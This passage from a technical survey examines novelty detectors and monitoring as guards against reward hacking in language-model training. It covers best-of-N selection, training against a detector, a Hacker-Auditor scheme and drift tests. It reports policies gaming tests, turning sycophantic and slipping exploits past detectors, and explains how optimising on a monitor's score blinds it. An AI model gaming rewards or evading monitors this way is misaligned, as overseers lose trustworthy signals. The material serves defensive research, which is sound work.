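$$P\Big(h(x) > \max_{\lVert z'-z\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} h(z')\Big)$$

Here $x$ is a random familiar image, $z$ a random unfamiliar one, $h$ the system's confidence, and $\epsilon$ the largest permitted change to any pixel value, set at 0.01 of the brightness range. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC on unaltered house numbers was 0.983. The strongest attacks lowered it to 0.541, and the proof guaranteed a minimum of 0.533. Accuracy was 95.0%, the same as an ordinary classifier's, while a model trained by the 2020 method reached 87.4%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the guaranteed AUROC was only 0.197.

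Even the better figure guarantees little more than chance performance, and it is an average over the test images that covers only small alterations of them. Meinke and colleagues explain that the worst case over all unfamiliar inputs would be close to zero if even one received high confidence. They add that no current method can give a useful guarantee for the false positive rate at a fixed threshold.

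*Randomised smoothing* works with a network of any size. It runs the network on many copies of the input with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added, and takes the most common answer. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, gives the radius within which that answer cannot change:

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(E_0) - \Phi^{-1}(E_1)\Big)$$

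$E_0$ is a lower confidence limit on the share of copies that give the top answer, $E_1$ is an upper limit for the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal probability. Suppose there are two possible answers, $\sigma$ is 0.5, and all the copies agree. At 99.9% confidence, the certified radius is 0.75 with 100 copies and 1.23 with 1,000, so certification takes hundreds of model runs for each input. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) uses smoothing to certify a detector without retraining the network.

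Because certificates are hard to obtain, some researchers accept weaker ones. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes methods that replace a guarantee for each input with one that holds on average over inputs. An average guarantee suits data that was not chosen by search, but an optimiser may settle on the inputs where the guarantee fails.

All these certificates also assume that a small change to an input preserves its meaning, but a small change to text can alter what it says, as in the "January" and "July" answers.

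### The arithmetic of selection

A policy can profit from a detector's mistakes without any search against the detector. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is an exploit, the detector misses 10% of exploits, and the developer discards every flagged response. One response in 10,000 is then an unflagged exploit, and the chance that at least one appears among $N$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^N$$

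| Samples | Chance of an unflagged exploit |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 60,000 | 99.8% |

If exploits outscore all honest responses, best-of-N returns an exploit whenever one is present. The detector's average performance is the same in every row. If the detector missed 1% of exploits, the chance of returning one would not reach 63% until 100,000 samples, which adds only 2.3 nats to the KL divergence of best-of-N.

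These figures assume that exploits are equally likely on every prompt. The overall rate is the same if exploits occur on only one prompt in 100 and make up 10% of responses there. On those prompts, the chance of at least one exploit is then about 15% among 16 samples and practically 100% among 10,000. The chance is zero on all other prompts, so the average over all prompts cannot exceed 1%.

Reinforcement learning can find unflagged exploits without drawing thousands of samples from one prompt. With 16 samples for each of 10,000 prompts, a developer should expect about 16 unflagged exploits. Training raises the probability of each one and of similar responses to other prompts.

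### Watching a detector and training on it

A developer can monitor a detector's score without changing the reward, or include the score in the reward, as Yu and colleagues do with their novelty penalty and Miao and colleagues with their distance penalty. A simple model illustrates the difference. A policy that exactly maximises the KL-penalised reward multiplies the odds of a response that earns $\Delta$ extra points by $e^{\Delta/\tau}$. The model uses the same exploits and detector, and assumes that a flag cancels the extra points when the score is part of the reward.

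| Extra reward $\Delta/\tau$ | Watched: exploits | Watched: flagged exploits | In the reward: exploits | In the reward: flagged exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 6.9 | 50% | 45% | 9% | 0.08% |
| 9.2 | 91% | 82% | 50% | 0.05% |

Percentages are shares of the policy's responses. When the developer only monitors the detector's alarms, flagged and missed exploits earn the same reward, so both grow at the same rate. The detector still misses one in ten exploits, but the number of alarms rises several hundredfold, and a developer would stop the run long before half the responses were exploits.

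Including the detector's score in the reward reduces exploits at every level of optimisation. It also removes the detector's warning, because training favours only the exploits the detector misses. In the last row, half the responses are exploits, yet the detector flags fewer responses than it did before training. A second detector, kept out of the reward, would restore the warning only if it caught exploits the first one missed, which is less likely if both use the same features.

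A detector used only for monitoring can still influence the result through the developer's choices. Suppose a run that has learned an exploit has a 5% chance of raising no alarm. If the developer tries 20 settings that all lead to the exploit, and would release any policy that raises no alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

Wang and colleagues warn that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them. Retraining the detector on new exploits may therefore not remove its blind spots.

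### A detector trained against an evading policy

One answer is to have a second policy hunt for exploits before the real training starts. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, keep a reward model fixed and train two networks against it. The *Auditor* reads the reward model's internal vector for a response and estimates the probability $A$ that the response is genuine. The *Hacker* is a language model trained to maximise

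$$r(x,y) + 0.5\log A$$

minus a KL penalty. A response that the Auditor rates 0.9 costs the Hacker 0.05 points, and one rated 0.1 costs 1.15. The researchers keep updating the Auditor on the Hacker's new responses and on a store of earlier ones that it failed to catch.

Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may simply be good, so Beigi and colleagues use the product $(1-C)\,G$ to decide which ones to label as exploits. $G$ is the response's reward minus the reward of the answer annotators preferred, divided by the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer scores 3, the rejected answer 1 and the Hacker's response 5, $G$ is 1. $C$ is the cosine, in the reward model's internal space, between the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one and the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's response. When $G$ is 1, the product is 0.8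 if $C$ is 0.2 and 0.1 if $C$ is 0.9.

They then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward $r\cdot A^{\gamma}$, where $A$ is the Auditor's score and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. On average the Auditor gave 0.89 to genuine responses and 0.21 to exploits with equally high rewards. With $\gamma = 2$, these scores become multipliers of 0.79 and 0.04, so an exploit loses nearly all its reward. This works only for positive rewards, since multiplying a reward of −2 by 0.04 would raise it to −0.08.

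The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. *Sycophancy* is the rate at which the policy gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and *gaming* is the rate at which it passes visible software tests by cheating.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming | Code passing hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
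| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward model ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| With the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The two other models, each with 7 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. These outcomes are better evidence than the Auditor's own scores, because hidden tests do not depend on the Auditor. When the researchers raised the weight on the Hacker's incentive to evade from 0.1 to 0.5, the Auditor's average AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.82.

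Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining a reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get round, while the Auditor acts throughout training. But the Auditor and the reward model are both frozen, so the product of their outputs is also a fixed reward, which a policy could in principle get round. The policy trained with the Auditor still games tests nearly five times as often as the starting policy. Selection for exploits the Auditor misses would produce this increase, but the exploits it catches also keep a small part of their reward, which could contribute.

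The Auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of genuine responses and of exploits, depending on the task. For sycophancy, it had a false alarm rate of 6.8% and a miss rate of 8.6%, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.85 on the same data. The paper's AUROC for sycophancy is 0.82, so the two results must come from different test data.

The Auditor detects exploits it was not trained on better when they resemble the one it was trained on. When it was trained on sycophancy and tested on excessive length, or the reverse, its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.77, close to the 0.79 to 0.82 for an Auditor trained on the exploit in question. Between either of these and test gaming, the AUROC was 0.55 to 0.62, not far above chance. An Auditor trained on sycophancy lowered gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, about what a KL penalty alone achieved with Llama-2 in the main comparison.

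The Hacker's behavior generalized more readily. Training it only to game tests raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. A policy may therefore learn kinds of exploits that the developer has not trained an Auditor for.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss failures that come from the preference data itself. Feature collapse in the reward model would also prevent the Auditor from detecting failures, because it uses the same features. The full procedure took about 72 hours on eight GPUs, for models far smaller than current ones.

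### When ordinary training resembles an attack

An attack on an image detector adjusts thousands of pixel values at once, using the detector's gradient to choose each change. Reinforcement learning gives a language model one number per response and can reinforce only responses the model has sampled. An exploit with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly not appear in ten million responses. The near-zero AUROCs reported for image detectors therefore overstate the danger from an optimiser that never uses the detector's score.

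Training can still reach very improbable responses in steps. Suppose an exploit combines four changes, each of which appears independently in one of every 1,000 responses. All four appear together in about one response in a trillion. If each change raises the reward by itself, training can make the first one common, then the second, and so on.

The relation between the detector's score and the reward matters just as much. Under the energy score that LeVine and colleagues tested, highly rewarded responses look in-distribution, so an optimiser that ignores the detector still evades it as surely as an attacker would. The distance that Miao and colleagues compute tends to grow when the reward is extreme. If that kind of detector is kept out of the reward, ordinary training can be less of a threat than a random sample of exploits would suggest.

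## Detecting novelty in a classifier's inputs and in a policy's own outputs

Researchers developed most novelty detectors for classifiers whose inputs come from the outside world. If a clinic uses a network to sort patients' photographs of moles and receives a strange one, it can't ask for a thousand more like it. A developer training a policy can generate more responses like an unfamiliar one, because the developer's own model writes them. This access makes several kinds of detection easier. But unlike the patients, the policy is trained to produce inputs that score well.

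### Drawing samples at will

In reward training, a developer can sample thousands of responses from the current policy and from the starting model, and look for directions in which their representations differ. This is legitimate because the developer has access to the policy's outputs. Li and colleagues could find such directions for images only by using the unfamiliar images themselves, which a real image detector would not have.

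The gain can be large. In the earlier example, the representation has 4,096 independent numbers, unfamiliar items are shifted by 3 in one unknown direction, and a distance over all directions had an AUROC of 0.53. If the developer instead averages the representations of 1,000 responses from each model and scores new responses along the line between the two averages, the AUROC is about 0.94. With 10,000 responses from each model, it is about 0.98.

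These figures assume that every response from the current policy carries the shift. If only one in 100 does, the two averages differ by 0.03 instead of 3, and sampling noise hides the difference. Even with 10,000 responses from each model, the AUROC for the shifted responses falls to about 0.53. Sampling many responses therefore makes widespread changes much easier to detect but helps little with rare exploits.

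### Reading the policy's probabilities

A language model gives an exact probability for any response, whereas nobody can calculate the probability that a patient will send a particular photograph. Only people with access to the model can use these probabilities, and LeVine and colleagues point out that methods relying on internal probabilities do not work for closed models.

A developer can use these probabilities to correct the reward model as well as to measure KL divergence. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from the fact that annotators usually compare responses written by the starting model $\pi_0$. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, training on these comparisons gives the best fit for those responses, which is generally not the best fit for the responses of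 a later policy $\pi$. Collecting more comparisons from the starting model does not change this.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the same comparisons, counting each one in proportion to how likely the current policy is to write both responses:

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

Reweighting the comparisons takes no new labels, but a few comparisons soon carry nearly all the weight. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would be as informative. If the log ratios of single responses are normally distributed and the KL divergence is $K$ nats, the effective sample size is the number of comparisons times $e^{-4K}$. For 100,000 comparisons, that is about 1,800 at one nat, 34 at two nats and less than one at three.

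Because of this instability, Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights until they are nearly equal. With their settings, a comparison that had become $e^{100}$ times less likely would keep about 90% of its weight, and no comparison's weight could rise by more than about 0.2%.

The unflattened weights are still useful as a warning, because an effective sample size near zero means the existing labels provide almost no direct evidence about the responses the policy now writes. The reward model may still generalise and score those responses correctly, but we can't tell from the weights whether it does.

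### One response or a thousand

The clinic has to decide about each photograph as it arrives, but a developer who only wants to know whether to stop a training run can judge many responses together, which is much easier.

A habit that is unremarkable in one response, such as opening with a compliment, can stand out across several hundred. The share of outliers that Miao and colleagues track during training relies on the same effect.

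Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test for comparing a model with a changed version of itself. The test is sequential, so a developer can check the evidence as responses accumulate and stop once it is strong enough, while keeping the false alarm rate controlled. They tried it on changes in toxicity and translation performance, and hundreds of prompts were enough to detect a change. The test also has a tolerance setting for ignoring small changes. Developers need this during training, because the policy is supposed to change and a test for any difference would always raise an alarm.

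That test measures a behaviour chosen in advance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to look for changes that nobody has listed. For each kind of prompt, the researchers collect paired responses from two models and hold out some prompts. They typically show a language model 20 pairs and ask it to describe the difference in a sentence. They then test that sentence on the held-out prompts, without revealing which model wrote which response.

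A sentence that fits 20 pairs could fit them by chance, so it's important to test it on held-out pairs. If a judge used the sentence to guess which model wrote which response and was right on 65 of 100 new pairs, the probability of doing at least that well by random guessing would be less than 1 in 500.

Unlike a distance, a description in words, such as "the new model names a specific drug dose more often", also gives a person something specific to check, and checking can show whether the change is an improvement or an exploit. However, a population test doesn't identify which responses to discard, so it can't replace a detector that filters single responses. Like the averages above, it is also weak when an exploit is rare.

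### Comparing answers to the same prompt

A developer can keep old versions of the policy and compare their outputs on the same prompt, which removes the variation caused by the prompt. The clinic can't make the equivalent comparison because it can't find out what the same patient would have sent last year.

Suppose a policy learns to pad its answers with 60 words of filler. Typical answer length has a standard deviation of 80 words across prompts, while answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of only 30 words. A detector that compares an answer's length with the lengths of all reference answers has an AUROC of about 0.69. A detector that compares it with the average length of the starting model's answers to the same prompt has an AUROC of 0.92, and it does almost as well when it estimates that average from 16 sampled answers.

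A developer can also examine the internal activity of the model that produced the response, while the clinic has no equivalent for its patients. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* takes one query with four fixed responses and compares the policy's internal activity on them at different training steps. Because the text stays the same, any difference comes from the policy. The method feeds this activity to the reward model so that the reward model can adapt as the policy changes.

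Conditioning on the prompt makes unfamiliar responses easier to detect, but it can hide unfamiliar prompts. Suppose a user asks a question in Welsh and annotators never compared any Welsh answers. The policy's reply may look just like the starting model's, so comparing the two won't flag the reply, even though nobody has checked the reward model on either. Prompts come to a policy from outside, as photographs come to a classifier, so developers need a separate check for them. That check may be harder, as LeVine and colleagues found with translated prompts.

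### Outputs that training is meant to change

Three properties of a policy's outputs make detection harder. Training selects responses for high reward, which favours any exploits that the detector misses. The responses also change with every update, so a threshold chosen early in training may not suit later ones. Finally, the developer wants the responses to become better than the reference data, whereas the clinic does not want its patients' photographs to differ from its network's training data.

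A successful training run can move a policy's outputs far from where they started. Ackermann and colleagues measured how often a policy's summaries beat the reference summaries, according to a larger reward model. With Pythia 1B, a small open language model, their full method raised this win rate from 17.8% to 73.6%. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it rose from 31.6% to 89.6%. A perfect novelty detector would have flagged all the improved summaries.

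### What the reference data declares safe

A developer who relies on a detector accepts the reward without further checks for anything similar to the reference data. What the detector passes depends on which of the three usual kinds of reference data the developer chooses.

| Reference data | What it treats as validated | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The comparisons that trained the reward model | Every kind of text the annotators compared | Annotators' mistakes count as safe |
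| The starting model's responses | Every habit of the starting model | Nobody may have compared responses of that kind |
| Recent samples from the current policy | Whatever the policy already does | Exploits it has already learned count as safe |

The training comparisons are the closest of the three to the validated region, but they may not resemble the policy's writing. Liu and colleagues' PRISM example compares an answer from Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, with one from GPT-4. A third model trained on such data could write good answers unlike either, and a detector would flag them. The detector would also treat the rejected answers as familiar, which is harmless only if the reward model learned to score them low. LeVine and colleagues also avoided distances from the training set because developers don't always release that data.

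*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) defines the familiar region token by token, using the next-token distribution of the reward model's training data. Its method penalises the estimated value of outputs outside that region and leaves the rest alone. The paper proves that training steadily improves the policy until it reaches the best one inside the region. But the region can include wrong answers. For example, "July" may be a likely next word after "Earth is closest to the Sun in", although the correct month is January. Whether the resulting policy is really the best one in the region also depends on the reward model being right.

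The starting model's responses are convenient to use because a developer can generate them for any prompt. Miao and colleagues trained their reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then used the starting model's responses as the familiar group on other prompts as well, including those of AlpacaFarm, a separate set of instructions. The starting model's answers to AlpacaFarm prompts therefore counted as ordinary, even though the reward model had not been trained on any comparisons from that set. If the starting model already had a bad habit that the reward model scored highly, the detector would not flag it.

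Samples from the current policy are good for noticing a sudden change between two checkpoints. As a standard of safety they are circular unless someone has checked the reward on them. Ackermann and colleagues deal with this by moving the reference of their KL penalty to the latest policy only after retraining the reward model with the new weights. They tested the parts of the method separately on summaries, with one run for each version:

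| Training | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| Moved KL reference, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Most of the gain came from moving the reference, without any change to the reward model. The original reference was apparently too narrow, so the penalty held the policy back from responses that the reward model still scored usefully. Loosening the original penalty without moving its reference also helped, but less than the full method. The models were small and another reward model judged the results, but the gain persisted when GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the verdicts (57.0% for ordinary training against 70.4% for three stages).

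Keeping a policy close to any reference does not repair the reward it is trained on. Wang and colleagues argue that reducing optimisation pressure cannot fix an unreliable reward signal, and they recommend combining limits on drift with changes to the reward itself.

### Caution, a penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues call their novelty penalty *caution* because it reverses an older technique called curiosity. In curiosity-driven reinforcement learning, an agent earns extra reward for reaching situations that a small network predicts badly, so it explores. Caution subtracts the prediction error instead. It works in four steps:

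1. Sample ordinary responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the policy, to training problems from the maths set GSM8K. This needs no labels, and 5,000 examples at most.
2. Run each response through the reward model and record the internal vector $T(x,y)$ after the tenth layer.
3. Train a separate network $P$ to reproduce that vector from the same prompt and response.
4. For each new candidate, compute

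$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

and return the candidate with the highest result.

The researchers first rescale the reward and the error to each have mean 0 and variance 1. In their experiments, $\lambda$ is a mixing weight, with 0 for the reward alone and 1 for the penalty alone. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

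| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BBH-Hard (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

At N = 512, the penalty alone came within a point of the combination on GSM8K and beat it on both harder tasks. The results are not very sensitive to the mixing weight. Final accuracy on GSM8K was between 79.8% and 81.0% for any $\lambda$ from 0.6 to 1.

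Yu and colleagues read these results as evidence that prediction error can detect out-of-distribution text. They also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified model where a response is a normally distributed vector and its true quality depends on only a few directions. The learned reward agrees with the true quality in those directions, so all its errors come from the other directions. The penalty grows as a response moves into those other directions.

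The theorem thus assumes that wrong scores come only from unfamiliar directions, which is the claim in dispute. The two kettle answers, which have identical features but different quality, can't occur in its model. The model also doesn't reproduce the 7.7-point drop in accuracy seen in the experiments. If the familiar and unfamiliar directions vary independently, ordinary best-of-N keeps improving as N grows, only more slowly than it should, and the theorem shows that caution can recover the lost part of the gain.

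### Invalid rewards or typical answers

Several details support the other explanation, that the penalty simply favours typical answers, which are more often right.

On GSM8K, the candidates and the reference data come from the same policy, on the same kind of problem. None of the candidates is new by the definition used so far, so the penalty ranks familiar responses by how typical they are. Best-of-N with 512 samples shifts the distribution of the chosen responses by about 5.2 nats, but each candidate is still a sample from the starting policy.

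The penalty also selects good answers when used without a reward. On BBH-Hard, choosing by the penalty alone reaches 22.1% accuracy, while a single random answer is right at most about 17% of the time, give or take a point of sampling noise. This bound holds because all three methods must have the same accuracy at N = 1, where there is only one answer to choose, and that accuracy can't be higher than the lowest of their three peaks. If the penalty only detected invalid rewards, there would be no reason to expect it to beat a random choice when no reward is in use.

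This extra accuracy most likely comes from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number after a marker. Yu and colleagues say that on easier problems most responses contain the correct answer but not all follow the required format, and the penalty filters out those that don't. One of their examples asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's laundry, given that Sarah does 400 pounds, which is four times David's amount and twice Raymond's. One response halved the wrong number, gave 50 pounds instead of 100, and left out the marker. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000 responses, and the combined score ranked it 996th. In another example, a short, correct and properly formatted answer moved from 976th to first.

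Both changes are improvements, but correctness and format go together in each case. If the laundry answer had ended with the marker and "50", it would probably have looked much more familiar and still been wrong.

BBH-Hard shows the difference between the two explanations most clearly. The predictor was trained only on maths problems, so a good detector should flag the reward on every BBH-Hard response as unreliable, and the fall in accuracy to 1.7% would justify this. But the method uses caution only to compare answers to the same prompt, so any penalty they all share cancels out. It can't show that the reward model is unreliable on the whole task, and it did best at choosing among the answers when it ignored the reward.

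Some evidence favours detection. When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor to copy a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's features, the best final accuracy on GSM8K was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution. They conclude that novelty has to be measured in features that matter to the reward. The result fits their account, but another possible explanation is that the reward model's features carry more information about format and layout than random ones do.

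A more accurate predictor did not improve results either. A full-size version had about half the prediction error of a simpler one (0.127 against 0.242), but its final accuracy was lower (80.2% against 82.2%). Yu and colleagues explain that a strong predictor also learns to reproduce the features of unfamiliar responses, which weakens the novelty signal. A developer therefore can't choose a predictor by how well it fits the reference data.

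An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by grouping responses by penalty and measuring, within each group, how often the reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question. If the penalty detects invalid rewards, the ranking should be good among low-penalty responses and poor among high-penalty ones. If the penalty only favours typical answers, the ranking should be about equally good in both groups, and the low-penalty group should just contain more right answers.

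## Slow drift during training versus fixed test sets

A standard detection benchmark has one familiar dataset, one shifted dataset and one threshold. The shift happens all at once, and the benchmark labels each item with the set it came from. A policy in training changes a little with every update, so its responses become unfamiliar gradually. Whoever monitors the run has to choose what to compare each batch with, how often to check and how much change to accept.

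### A small shift, repeated forty times

Suppose a novelty score has a standard deviation of 1 at every checkpoint, and training raises its mean by 0.05 between consecutive checkpoints. The developer scores a batch of 256 responses at each checkpoint. The difference between two batch means has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/256}$, or 0.088, so comparing consecutive checkpoints gives an average z (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 0.6. If the developer raises an alarm whenever z exceeds 3, about three in four runs of 40 checkpoints will have no alarm.

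By then the mean has moved two standard deviations. Comparing the current batch with one saved from the starting policy gives a z of about 23.

| Checkpoint | Shift since the start | z against the previous checkpoint | z against the start | AUROC for single responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 5.7 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 11.3 | 0.76 |
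| 40 | 2.00 | 0.6 | 22.6 | 0.92 |

The last column measures how well the score separates a checkpoint's responses from the starting policy's. A benchmark that used the starting policy's responses as its familiar set and checkpoint 40's as its shifted set would give the detector an AUROC of 0.92, but it would not show that the detector performed close to chance for the first several checkpoints.

The 40 differences between neighbouring checkpoints add up to the difference between checkpoint 40 and the start, because every batch in between is added once and subtracted once. A developer who tests each difference separately and then discards it loses the information about total drift that the sum contains.

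A real batch of 256 responses usually gives the developer less information than 256 independent responses would, because it includes several responses to the same prompt. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, for example, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) sampled eight responses to each of 32 prompts at every training step. If scores for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 256 responses provide about as much information as 57 independent ones, and the z values of 0.6 and 23 fall to 0.3 and 11. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint recovers much of the loss.

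### Alarms for honest improvement

A comparison with the starting policy detects movement in any direction, including improvement. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on competition maths for 100 steps. In one run, the reward was based on checking each final answer against the answer key, which is hard to exploit. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 72.2% to 76.9%, and the average response grew from 837 tokens to 1,049. If response lengths have a standard deviation of 600 tokens, comparing two batches of 256 responses would give a z-score of 4 for that growth. A developer who stopped the run at that alarm would have lost the improvement in accuracy.

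Length had a different meaning in Yang and colleagues' science run. Late in training, every response hit the length limit, and the stronger judge's grade had fallen about 22 points from its peak. A length monitor would have raised an alarm in both runs.

Comparing each checkpoint with the one ten steps earlier in the sequence would avoid flagging the policy for its total drift. In the example above, z would then stay at 5.7 for as long as the drift continued. But this z measures only how fast the policy is changing, which doesn't reliably separate exploitation from improvement, because a policy can improve quickly or exploit the reward model slowly.

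### Adding up evidence

Checking a run many times makes a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 1% false alarm rate and the developer makes 100 checks, 63% of runs in which nothing changes will produce at least one alarm. Keeping the rate at 1% per run requires a rate of about 0.01% per check, which raises the threshold on z from 2.3 to 3.7. The stricter threshold delays detection only slightly in the drift example, where the average z passes it at the seventh checkpoint instead of the fifth.

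These figures treat the checks as independent. If the developer compares every checkpoint with the same saved batch of 256, the same sampling error affects every comparison, and one unrepresentative batch can cause repeated false alarms. A saved sample of 10,000 responses nearly removes this problem.

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests for data that arrive over time, as background to its own detector. In one, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the analyst keeps a running ratio of how likely the data are under a change to how likely they are under no change. The analyst stops sampling when the ratio crosses an upper boundary, accepting the change, or a lower one, rejecting it.

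For a false alarm rate $\alpha$ and a miss rate $\beta$, the boundaries are approximately $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and $\beta/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha$ = 1% and $\beta$ = 10%, they are 90 and 0.10. To detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the test needs about 191 responses on average. A test with the same error rates and a fixed sample size needs about 325.

Wald's test assumes that all the data come from one of the two sources. A training run may start out normal and go wrong at an unknown time, and E. S. Page's cumulative sum handles that case:

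$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here $z_t$ is the distance of batch $t$ from the reference in standard errors, $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation, and the alarm sounds when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The sum can't go below zero, so a long normal period at the start does not delay a later alarm.

With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, an unchanged policy causes a false alarm about once in 940 checkpoints, or in roughly one in ten runs of 100 checkpoints. If the mean score moves once by 0.05 and stays there, each batch has an average z of 0.8 when measured against a very large reference sample, and the cumulative sum raises an alarm after about 15 checkpoints. Testing each batch separately with a threshold of 3 takes about 72 checkpoints and gives slightly more false alarms. If the mean instead keeps rising by 0.05 per checkpoint, both methods raise an alarm at around the fourth checkpoint.

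All of these false alarm rates depend on the assumption that nothing changes unless something is wrong. The first training update breaks that assumption, so the developer needs to know how much change is normal in a healthy run.

### Scores that drift when nothing is wrong

Researchers who build detectors for simulated robots and games have met a similar problem. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested 15 detectors in six environments, with ten trained policies in each. The policies stayed fixed during the tests. One third of the way through an episode, the researchers introduced a fault such as a noisy sensor or a stuck motor.

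Detector scores tend to rise during an episode even without a fault, so comparing scores after a fault with scores earlier in the same episode can make a detector look better than it is. Many detectors predict the next state and use the error as their score, and this error typically grows later in an episode, for example when a robot makes contact with something. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of fault-free episodes as faulty, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find a fault.

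Their solution is to compare each score with the score at the same timestep of a clean episode with the same random seed. In an earlier benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, matched comparison lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54. Matching can also change which design looks best. In a pilot study without matching, adding the agent's actions to the detector's input seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09, but the full matched study found a gain of only 0.01. The pilot used a single policy, so matching may not explain the whole difference.

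Page's cumulative sum did poorly in the matched comparison, with an average AUROC of 0.740 against 0.958 for the best detector, possibly because the sum also accumulates harmless deviations. AUROC does not measure how early an alarm comes, and early alarms are the main purpose of the method. Applying a sequential rule to a stronger detector, DEXTER, left its average almost unchanged (0.900 with the rule, 0.905 without). Averaging the best detector's score over the last 20 timesteps helped more, adding 0.040 at a middle level of fault severity.

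These averages are weak evidence about slow drift because they include only faults that begin abruptly. Mittag and colleagues designed a fault that grows over 200 to 400 timesteps, but left it out of the main comparison because its severe versions were numerically unstable in three of the six environments.

In reward training, the equivalent of a clean episode is a second run from the same starting model, on the same prompts, with a reward the developer trusts. Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiments allow this comparison for response length. After 100 steps, responses averaged 1,056 tokens with a learned judge as the reward and 1,049 with the answer key, up from 837 for the starting model. Comparing the judge-trained model only with the starting model would suggest drift. Because the two trained models' averages are so close, Agnihotri and Kapoor argue that the longer responses came from learning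 and not from exploiting the judge.

Developers rarely have the matched run for tasks where a guard is most needed, since a developer with a trusted reward could train on it directly. A developer could record normal drift on maths, where answers are checkable, and use it as the standard for a task without an answer key. This assumes that healthy training moves the policy in similar ways on both tasks. The number of runs required is another obstacle. Mittag and colleagues estimated the normal score at each timestep from 20 clean episodes, and the equivalent here would be 20 full training runs.

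### How much a late alarm costs

The *lead time* of an alarm is the number of training steps from the alarm to the peak of the gold reward. It is positive if the alarm comes first. Measuring it requires a gold reward curve, and few detector studies have one.

Yang and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge and GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Their remedy for reward hacking, Rubric Dropout, removes a random subset of the rubric's criteria from the reward at each step, so that no criterion is guaranteed to be rewarded every time. The table gives the stronger judge's grades for their 8-billion-parameter models.

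| Run | Peak grade | Average grade, steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

On the science task, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a policy about 17 points better than the late average. Dropout recovered only 7 of those points. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of stopping, because the peak is the best of about 30 noisy measurements from a single run.

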